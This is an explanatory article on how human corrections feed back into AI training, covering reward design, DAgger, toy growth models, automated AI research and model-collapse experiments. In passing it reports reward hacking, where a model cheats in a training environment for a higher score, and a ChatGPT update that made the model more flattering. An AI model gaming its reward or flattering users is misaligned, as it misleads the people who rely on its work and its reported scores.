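# Feedback loops between human corrections and AI capability: sustained improvement or drift

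## What are feedback loops between human corrections and AI?

People often change what AI systems produce, and developers use many of those changes to train later systems. This creates a feedback loop in which a model's output shapes what people do next, which in turn shapes the next model. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes the same pattern in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Recommenders are trained on users' choices, and their suggestions influence the choices used in the next round of training. Forecasters disagree about where the loop leads for systems that write text and code. Some expect gains that build on one another, while others expect the gains to level off, or the models to move away from what people want or get worse.

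One pass through such a loop can be as small as a one-line edit. Suppose a programmer is writing the checkout page of an online shop, and a coding assistant proposes the line `shipping = 5`. The shop ships large orders for free, so she changes the line to `shipping = 0 if total > 50 else 5`. The assistant logs the surrounding code, its proposal, and her final line. The assistant's developer trains the next version to write her line when given that surrounding code, then releases it to her and all other users. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a roughly similar loop for programmers at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

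Her change is a correction, meaning a change a person makes to an AI output because it is wrong or unsuitable. It also contained a fact about the shop that the model had no access to. The whole process is a round, in which the model produces something, people respond, and the developer updates the model (or people update the work itself).

### How a model learns

A language model starts as a huge set of numbers, which training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, mostly from the internet, until it has broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers therefore don't repeat pretraining every time a user corrects an output.

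Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand lines that programmers corrected. It makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the examples. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code edits, found that training on good examples teaches a model what a good edit looks like but can't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad.

Reinforcement learning can. The model produces its own outputs, each output earns a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example from the code editor Cursor. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns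 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model does best by speaking up when p is above 25% and otherwise showing nothing. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also depends on the size of the suggestion.)

For code or mathematics, a program can often determine the reward by checking the answer. No such program exists for a polite email, and asking a person to grade every attempt would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the grade a person would give. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a reward model is convenient because it can grade outputs no human has seen. However, its grades for those outputs can be wrong.

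On-policy data is generated by the same version of the model that the developer is training. Cursor's method depends on it because, after each update, the logged suggestions come from an older model, and the mathematics of the update no longer quite holds for them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to explain the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Learning from your own games is on-policy, and teaches you about positions you actually reach. Watching a grandmaster is off-policy, and shows you excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. A human correction resembles off-policy data because a human wrote the better line, but it also resembles on-policy data because it was written where a deployed model had just gone wrong.

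Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. Microsoft's engineers wanted Copilot to propose several related edits at once, but their existing examples mostly contained one edit each. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how they had their strongest model predict the next edit, kept the prediction if it passed a set of validity checks, and repeated this for up to ten edits. Those checks are an example of a verifier, which is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects outputs before training. Developers can also mix in reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually human-made.

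### Rating, selecting, correcting, extending

People respond to AI output in four main ways. They rate it with a thumbs-up or a score. They select it by choosing one of several answers or accepting a suggestion. They correct it. They also extend it, for example by simplifying a proof or adding a feature to a program.

Types of feedback differ greatly in how much information they can give a model, and counting the options open to the person gives a rough idea of the gap. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines each type by its options: a rating is a number from a fixed range, a comparison is one of two outputs, and a correction is an output plus any change that turns it into another possible output. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most one bit of information, and a five-star rating about 2.3 bits. Someone who replaces one word in a twenty-word answer,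 drawing on a vocabulary of 50,000, picks one of a million possible changes, or about 20 bits. These figures are upper limits, since many of the options are implausible, but the order of magnitude is probably right. The limit for a correction grows with the length of the answer, while the limit for a grade stays the same. In Thinking Machines' example of a wrong sum, the feedback shows that "21" is wrong, but not whether the model mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake.

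A correction also contains the simpler kinds of feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) extracts three training signals from a single edit. The edited text is an example to imitate. The pair of texts is a preference, since the user evidently liked the new version better. The amount of editing is a score that the model can learn to lower. These signals fail in different ways. If a busy user fixes only the worst sentence, imitating the result teaches the model to write mediocre text, but the user still prefers the edited version to the original. In tests on two tasks with simulated users, combining the signals worked better than using any one alone.

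Some of the advantage comes from identifying the specific passages that need to change. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained on each small before-and-after pair. This worked better than training on ordinary A/B choices. It also worked better than training on full rewrites, so changing more text doesn't necessarily make a correction more useful for training.

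Corrections carry more information per response, but Metz and colleagues expect them to be noisier than comparisons, which they expect to be the most consistent kind of feedback because the person has so little room to vary. Corrections also take more effort, while a selection takes one keystroke. Cursor's suggestion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even one bit of feedback per request adds up to a lot of data. Corrections aren't always right, either. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround.

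Extensions are the hardest to place on this scale. An extension can contain far more new information than a correction, including ideas that were in neither the request nor the model's answer. But it provides little evidence of whether the original answer was good, and it is hard to link the extension to the quality of that answer. Dong and colleagues describe this problem in programming tasks that run for days or weeks, where it becomes unclear which of the model's proposals contributed to the final code.

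### How the contributions get back to a model

Paid labelling is the most direct route. Developers hire people to select, clean and label data and to score answers, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes. The developer decides what to ask and can check the quality, but pays for every label because people wouldn't otherwise rate pairs of responses. The labels typically take months to have an effect, since they are not used until the next release. OpenAI, for example, shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after launching it in ChatGPT.

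Feedback loops that use logs of product use can be much faster. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model to users and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the full cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. They expect user responses to arrive less often as models take on longer jobs and users come back only every few hours. Most other providers, however, train on static datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

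Logs also record work that nobody publishes, which Dong and colleagues believe is the vast majority of human problem-solving. Using this work requires removing private details and doing a good deal of other cleaning. At Tencent, software tracks the code before and after the cursor until the programmer moves on, then takes the code that is now between those two sections and passes it to a second model, which trims it to the length of one suggestion. A model has usually processed human corrections before they become training data.

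The third route is public text and code. A programmer posts the repaired code, or a writer publishes the edited article, and developers later collect it for pretraining. The delay varies but is probably between several months and a couple of years, because developers must collect and filter the data, then train the model for weeks or months. The published page rarely shows what the model first wrote, so the next model is trained on the repaired text without the original mistake.

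Published research is usually the slowest route. Unlike the others, it can change how developers train models as well as what they train them on. Thinking Machines' training method, in which a strong model grades every step of a weaker model's own attempts, drew on DAgger, an algorithm from a 2010 paper published about fifteen years earlier. The method also builds on a 2025 report from the Qwen team, so the route can be far shorter. Once a paper is public, every developer can use it, and its text can become training data for later models.

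### Four possible outcomes

Sustained improvement means that the model, or the work people do with it, keeps getting better at the intended task with each round. A plateau is a level at which further rounds bring no improvement. Drift is gradual movement away from the intended goal, even while the measured score rises. Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model output.

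Distinguishing sustained improvement from drift requires at least two measurements besides the score the loop is raising. One is performance on tasks that nobody has used for training, graded by people or programs outside the loop and always compared with that of the same early version of the model. The other is the variety of the model's outputs, including how well it handles rare cases.

| Outcome | Score used inside the loop | Fresh test from outside | Variety of outputs |
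|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained improvement | Rises | Keeps rising over many rounds | Holds up |
| Plateau | Levels off, or creeps up | Flat | Holds up |
| Drift | Rises | Flat or falling | May narrow |
| Collapse | Can look healthy at first | Falls, often on rare cases first | Shrinks |

The second column alone can't distinguish sustained improvement from drift, a plateau or the early stage of collapse, because a rising score is compatible with all four. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The Composer team notes that in a simulated training environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score.

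A score can mislead even when nobody is cheating. One example is the acceptance rate, the share of the suggestions shown to users that they accept. Cursor's new suggestion model had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor but made 21% fewer suggestions, so the number of accepted suggestions was only about 1% higher (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01). Users did benefit from fewer useless interruptions, but the 28% figure makes the gain in useful code look much larger than it was. Users may also accept a suggestion and then rewrite or delete it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), a paper on a code completion service for the automation tool Ansible, therefore introduced a "strong acceptance rate", which counts an accepted suggestion only if the user goes on to change less than half of it.

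In one randomised trial of a new Copilot model, users saw 7.7% more suggestions, but the amount of accepted code still in place 30 seconds later fell by 13.3%. The number of accepted suggestions didn't change by a statistically significant amount, so a team tracking only that number would have missed the loss. Pre-release tests weren't much of a guide either. Across 20 versions of the model, none of the relationships that Copilot's engineers reported between pre-release scores and results with users remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

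Public benchmarks also have a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls contamination, where the test questions end up in the training data. User trials can fail too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that looked good in most offline tests and with trial users but made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Users may also get used to a model's habits and accept more of its suggestions even though the suggestions haven't improved.

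A plateau is hard to prove even with good measurements. When Copilot's engineers tested the version they released, together with changes to the editor, accepted suggestions per user rose by 4.4%, plus or minus 7.4 percentage points. If every round of a loop added 4.4%, ten rounds would add 54%, but the result is also consistent with no gain, or with a loss of 3% a round.

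## Why might human corrections compound?

The case for compounding is that each round of corrections makes the next round more useful. Suppose the programmer from the online shop fixes the shipping line, and the assistant's next version gets shipping rules right. She now lets it draft the whole checkout page and turns to sales tax on foreign orders, where it makes mistakes that nobody has corrected before. Her next corrections cover harder material than her first one did. Stated generally, the argument has four premises:

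1. Corrections carry information that the model lacks.
2. Training absorbs that information, so the next model is better.
3. A better model attracts more use, or frees people to work on harder problems.
4. The next corrections are therefore more numerous or more valuable.

*Structural Dissolution* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, describes a similar four-step loop and argues that data in it has increasing returns because each extra piece improves the model in all its future interactions. That doesn't follow, because one shipping correction can help a million programmers and returns will still diminish if the model learns less from the second correction than from the first. The premises establish a loop, but whether it speeds up depends on how strong each link is.

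### How each premise could fail

Some corrections, like the shop's shipping rule, carry new information, but it is unclear how many do. People overlook mistakes or copy them into the corrected version, and they may slowly lose the skill to spot them. A checker who knows no more than the model can't add much information either.

It is hard to turn a correction into a lasting improvement. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a model may improve its answer while the user's complaint is in the conversation, but the improvement disappears once the complaint is gone. To make the improvement last, the developer has to work out how widely the complaint applies (does "make it shorter" mean this email, or every email?), and some replies give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Misra and colleagues add that the people who made the edits may have different preferences from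 those who use the next model.

Models can learn from users' replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model towards the answer it would have given had it already seen the user's reply. Training on real conversations this way improved the model's scores on standard tests without damaging its other abilities. Training can also teach a model the wrong thing, for instance when a model that learns from approval starts to flatter people, or when the training data contains more uncorrected AI text than corrected text.

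Companies already train models on data from people using their products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot model whose developers release each version, log millions of conversations, and pick examples from them to train the next. But the developers want to raise engagement, and more conversation doesn't necessarily bring harder problems or better corrections. People who trust a better model may also check it less, or stop building on its work.

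The last premise is probably the weakest. A better model leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to notice. Diminishing returns are an objection to this premise, and so is the possibility that AI will take over the correcting.

### Why fix the model's own mistakes?

A developer could buy more good examples instead of collecting corrections, so the argument also depends on corrections being worth more. The standard reason to think they are comes from robotics and games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compared two ways of teaching a program to copy an expert.

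In plain imitation, the program trains on recordings of the expert. If it picks a wrong action in a fraction e of the situations the expert meets, it makes about eT slips in a run of T steps. Each slip can take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of a race track, where it has no examples and may keep making mistakes until the run ends. If each slip spoils up to T steps, the total number of spoiled steps is on the order of eT × T, or eT².

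Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the program on situations that its own actions lead to. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the program trains on the demonstrations. The program then does the task itself, while the expert records the right action for every situation it reaches. The program trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then about ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is on the order of eT.

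If e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit for imitation is 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes, which is every step of the run. With corrections, the limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake if u is 1, or 5 if u is 5. The limit of 100 is a worst case. In an example Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2. This is about 29, still far more than the limit of 1 for corrections with u = 1.

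These figures depend on several assumptions. If a slip is unrecoverable, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also measure different things. Under DAgger, e is the error rate in situations that the program's own actions lead to, which may well be harder to learn. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T, so long tasks need an expert who stays available for a long time.

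DAgger helped much more in some experiments than in others. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, training on more laps of expert driving didn't reduce how often the program fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the "expert" was a planning program, the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. In handwriting recognition, however, DAgger only raised the share of correct characters from 83.6% to 85.5%. There, a mistake changes only one part of the next input, the previous letter, so it has little effect on later predictions.

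Later theory suggests the gap is smaller. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can also achieve a total error that grows in proportion to T. This requires the program to train with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the expert to always act the same way in the same situation. Language models normally train with this loss, so eT² is probably too pessimistic for many of their tasks. Foster and colleagues still think interactive correction is likely to help in practice, for reasons existing theory is too coarse to capture.

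Recent tests on language models point to a modest advantage from correcting a model in situations it reached itself. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) on jobs such as online shopping. Each student agent learned from a teacher, which was a copy of the same model with written guidance. In one variant, the teacher supplied the next action in situations the student had reached. This variant had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings, but it never beat learning from the teacher's own runs by more than 3.9 percentage points, and in the other two settings it was 0.6 points behind. More than 80% of the student's situations contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with less than 20% of the teacher's. In a separate test, the agents trained on the student's situations were also the best at recovering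 from errors.

The teacher has to replace the student's mistake rather than build on it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Thinking Machines' method, in which a strong teacher model grades a weaker student, but trained only on mathematics problems that the student often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight variants, probably because the teacher was grading how the student continued from a line that was already wrong. The main test had only 30 problems, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. With a weaker student and easier problems, the same method raised accuracy by 4.6 points.

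The strong model may be able to recover from a student's mistakes even when its grades don't help. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports that a teacher that took over when a student was in a bad situation did better than the student in every environment. The robotics project *DreamVLA* (2026) uses this by returning a simulated robot to a point in a failed attempt, letting an expert program continue from there, and training on the successful recoveries. A programmer who rewrites a bad line does something similar.

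### Two toy models

Even if corrections are worth more than examples, they may not compound. Two simple models with made-up numbers illustrate why.

In the first, a model gets some share of its answers wrong. In each round, corrections remove a share c of those errors, and retraining adds n new ones:

error next round = (1 − c) × error + n

Suppose a model's error rate starts at 0.30, and in each round corrections remove a fraction c = 0.3 of the errors while retraining adds n = 0.015 to the error rate. The error rate falls to 0.225, then 0.1725, and reaches about 0.057 after ten rounds. It levels off at n/c = 0.05, where corrections remove as many errors as retraining adds. Doubling c would halve that level. A model that started at 0.02 would get worse, with its error rate rising towards 0.05.

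For the error rate to keep falling, c has to rise or n has to fall as the model improves. If new errors always equalled 5% of the current error rate, for instance, the error rate would fall by a quarter every round towards zero. Corrections also become scarcer as the model improves. When the error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.05, each answer contains a sixth as many errors, so people have to use the model six times as much to produce the same number of corrections.

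Small reductions in a model's error rate can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. If every step of a task fails independently 30% of the time, a model has about an even chance of getting through 2 steps. At 5%, it has about the same chance of getting through 13, and each further halving of the error rate roughly doubles that number. Repeated halving could therefore show up as smaller and smaller gains in error rate but exponential growth in task length.

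In the second model, N is the number of useful contributions that people have made so far, including extensions as well as corrections, and capability is C = N^r. Doubling N multiplies capability by 2^r, or about 1.41 when r is 0.5. If contributions arrive at a constant rate, capability grows as t^r, where t is time. If they arrive in proportion to capability, because better models attract more of them, N grows at a rate of k × N^r for some constant k. The long-run results are very different:

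| r | Capability with a constant flow | Capability when the flow is proportional to capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Grows as t^0.5 | Grows as t |
| 0.8 | Grows as t^0.8 | Grows as t^4 |
| 1 | Grows as t | Exponential |
| 1.5 | Grows as t^1.5 | Faster than exponential |

If r = 0.5, a system that starts with 100 contributions has capability C = 10. With a constant 10 new contributions per round, C reaches 20 after 30 rounds, 30 after another 50, and 40 after another 70. If the number of new contributions per round always equals C instead, C rises by half a point per round, so each gain of 10 takes 20 rounds. Feedback turns slowing growth into steady growth, but the percentage gain still shrinks every round. Compounding in the strict sense, like interest on savings, requires r = 1.

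In the equation, capability reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on improvement being continuous, or on rounds getting shorter without limit. If every round takes some minimum time, capability can grow faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Loops that rely on people have such a minimum because someone has to read the output and respond.

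The assumption I would question most in a real product is the flow proportional to capability.

People have a limited number of hours, so the flow of corrections stops growing once everyone who will use a model is using it. The constant-flow column then describes the loop, unless each correction becomes more valuable.

### When does a loop accelerate?

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a general version of this condition for any system whose outputs can become new inputs. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of inputs takes less time than the last, so outputs have to more than double whenever cumulative inputs double. The r in the second toy model is the number of times outputs double per doubling of cumulative inputs.

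In Forethought's example, a system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output, which is 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. If 400 units of input then produce 40 of output, growth stays at 1%. If the 400 units produce 80 instead, growth rises to 2%, and if 800 then produce 320, it rises to 4%. If the 400 units produced only 30, growth would slow to 0.75%, even with the loop still running. World population growth is a real example of acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Forethought expects any such acceleration to end eventually, as the system approaches a physical limit.

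The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. One of their loops runs from capability to revenue, from revenue to data, and from data back to capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% more capable model brings in 5% more data, and 10% more data makes the model 3% more capable. The product is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and doubling either elasticity would raise it only to 0.3, still far below the 1 that this loop would need to accelerate by itself.

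The strength of a loop can also change over time. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) studies firms that use customer data to make better predictions. When a firm has little data, more data leads to better products, more sales and still more data, so returns increase. Later they diminish, because prediction errors can't fall below zero and some events are unpredictable. In the model, data can sustain growth only if it also feeds research and development. By analogy, corrections that only remove errors should eventually run out of errors to remove, while extensions that contain new ideas might continue to add capability.

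### Correcting AI or being replaced by it

AI research is the most important case, because better models can help people build the next ones. Ajeya Cotra described how this might happen in *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Researchers would first hand a small part of their work to existing models, making the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation could do harder tasks, so researchers would hand over more and get a bigger boost than before. If nothing blocked the process, AI would eventually do all of the research. Cotra thought the usual story of an intelligence explosion, in which people do all the research until a superintelligent system arrives and takes over, was too all-or-nothing.

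Her evidence at the time was anecdotal, such as the story of a researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Delegation has since become much more practical. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists these estimates as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

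Later rounds of delegation could matter more than earlier ones. If AI does half of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, the job goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. But as long as people have to do some of the work, their speed limits how fast the whole job can go. Running more copies of the same model may not remove that limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. It rejects as implausible the idea that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher.

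While the loop relies on people to correct AI, a better model doesn't give them more working hours. If AI replaces them, a better model directly supplies more research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which AI enlarges the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI. Limits on data and on computing power for experiments could still slow it. Forethought sees no strong loop of this kind while people do almost all of the thinking. It gives roughly even odds that better software alone would sustain acceleration, but that estimate assumes AI has already taken over the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find.

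CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the early stages of a self-improvement loop in today's research, while others see human researchers using tools in more ordinary ways. In either case, fast AI progress is weak evidence that human corrections compound. As AI takes on more of the research, it can also take on more of the checking and correcting, so progress could speed up while human corrections account for a shrinking share of it.

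## What happens when models train on uncorrected AI output?

If nobody corrects anything, c is zero in the first toy model above, and the error rate rises by the same amount every round. Model quality declines similarly in experiments where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. When developers keep the original data and add the new output to it, the decline is much smaller or absent in most experiments. Corrections therefore deserve more credit in a loop that would get worse without them than in one that would hold steady.

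### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a developer trains a code model on 1,000 scripts, only one of which handles leap years. The model learns the collection perfectly, so it writes a leap-year script one time in a thousand. It then writes 1,000 new scripts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them handles leap years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one has an example to learn from.

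If two leap-year scripts turn up by chance instead of one, the next model writes them twice as often. Each kind's share therefore moves up and down at random, but it can't recover from zero. After enough rounds, only one kind is left. The chance that a given kind survives equals its original share, which is 0.1% for the leap-year script.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the loss of rare cases through sampling statistical approximation error, and consider it the main cause of model collapse. They also describe two kinds of imperfect fitting. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks may be highest in the gap between them. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and remains even with unlimited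 data. Imperfect fitting can also add cases that never existed. The next model is trained on the damaged data as if it were real, so it reproduces the errors from both sampling and fitting and adds its own.

### How fast does variety shrink?

A bell curve makes the loss easy to calculate. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution, then fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Draw n numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, the estimate comes out too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds, the expected share of the original variance is:

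(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, a hundred rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37%. With n = 1,000, they leave about 90%.

The average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. At n = 100, the median run has only about 13% of its variance left after a hundred rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for this reason that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single training history. A developer trains only one sequence of models, so the average across thousands doesn't show what they are likely to get.

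Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 as the loop continues. Changes in variance multiply, so a 10% cut followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

Real training sets are much larger. By the formula, a set of a billion examples would lose about a billionth of its variance per round. Rare facts are in more danger because their survival depends on how often they appear. A fact that appears five times has about a 0.7% chance of vanishing in one round, however large the rest of the data is. Sampling error alone therefore probably doesn't explain why language models in experiments get worse within a few rounds. Imperfect fitting and the way researchers generate the text are likely to contribute more.

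### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real text from Wikipedia, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the text (a token is a word or part of a word), producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance fell only slightly, although those models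 also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Later generations mostly wrote text that the first model rated as highly probable, plus a few sequences that the first model would never have produced.

This is real damage, but a model 28 points worse, at 62, was still far better at the task than the model before fine-tuning. The researchers also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so strips out unusual wording before the next model trains. Some of the narrowing probably came from this method.

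### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that AI output on the web adds to the existing data rather than replacing it. To compare the two cases, they trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each new model trained either on its predecessor's stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

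When new data replaced the old, test error rose round after round. By the eighth round, one model wrote "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk". When new data was added to the old, test error stayed level or fell. Adding data also made the datasets larger, so the researchers tested replacement with datasets that grew to the same size. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. Error also rose faster when the models favoured likely words, which fits the concern about beam search.

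GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories dataset, so even the successful condition contained no human writing. It worked because the original stories stayed in the training set, which suggests that the quality and stability of reference data matter more than whether humans wrote it.

Accumulation didn't always stop the decline. It kept error roughly constant over eight rounds for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

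The team explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. In each round, the latest fitted rule produces new answers with fresh noise, and the next rule learns from them. If s is the error of the first fitted rule, the error after k rounds is:

- s × k with replacement
- s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) with accumulation

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With d input variables, T examples per round and noise of variance σ², s is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Ten inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1 give s = 10/100 = 0.1, and these results:

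| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

With replacement, the noise from every round passes to the next rule in full. When data accumulates instead, the batch added in round 10 is only a tenth of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted rule a tenth as far. Because the error is squared, that batch adds only a hundredth as much to it. The error in the middle column still grows slowly, so volume alone isn't enough to stop it.

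After 100 rounds, the original data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error is only 64% higher than the first model's. But the error never falls below the first model's either. The synthetic answers contain no information that the original data lacked, so the developer would have done best to stop after the first model. In this setting, an uncorrected loop can at best avoid getting worse, and any lasting improvement has to come from outside the loop.

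Later proofs have made the result more precise without removing its conditions. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) extended the analysis from average error to single training histories, for linear regression and bell curves. Collapse still occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the developer keeps the old data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proved that accumulation can prevent collapse for a much broader class of models, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructed models that break some of the standard statistical assumptions and can collapse arbitrarily fast even with the original data still in the training set.

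Training on all the accumulated data is also expensive. After 100 rounds, a developer has 100 times as much data to process, so developers are more likely to train on a sample of it. In experiments that do this, error seems to level off, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

### One real example per round

Preventing total collapse may take very little outside data. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters*, 2026), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the coin flip. They proved that a model in this class collapses if it trains by maximum likelihood on only its own output. Adding a single outside data point in every round can prevent this, even with infinitely many synthetic points. Regularisation, which penalises extreme settings during training, can also prevent collapse, though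 in one of their examples a regularised model still collapsed.

Suppose a model of a fair coin trains each round on a million of its own simulated flips. If its heads rate ever reaches 100%, it will produce heads forever. With one real flip added per round, tails will eventually return, but the model can still be badly wrong. Under Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for long-run behaviour, every heads rate from 0 to 100% is then equally likely. With 100 real flips per round, the rate usually stays within about 7 percentage points of 50%, and with 1,000 it stays within about 2. The number of simulated flips hardly affects these ranges.

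So one data point is enough to avoid total collapse, but an accurate model needs many. Moore-Colyer, in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, quotes Roudi as saying that engineers building "the next ChatGPT" can use the finding. That seems premature, since Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports that the team has found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger models next.

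### When a little synthetic data does harm

Some experiments point the other way. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse* (2023), Bohacek and Farid repeatedly retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on mixtures of real faces and faces it had generated. Quality improved slightly in the first round, but by the fifth the images were highly distorted at every mixing ratio. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) notes that this happened with as little as 3% synthetic data. A model retrained only on real faces produced images with no obvious faults, so retraining alone wasn't the cause.

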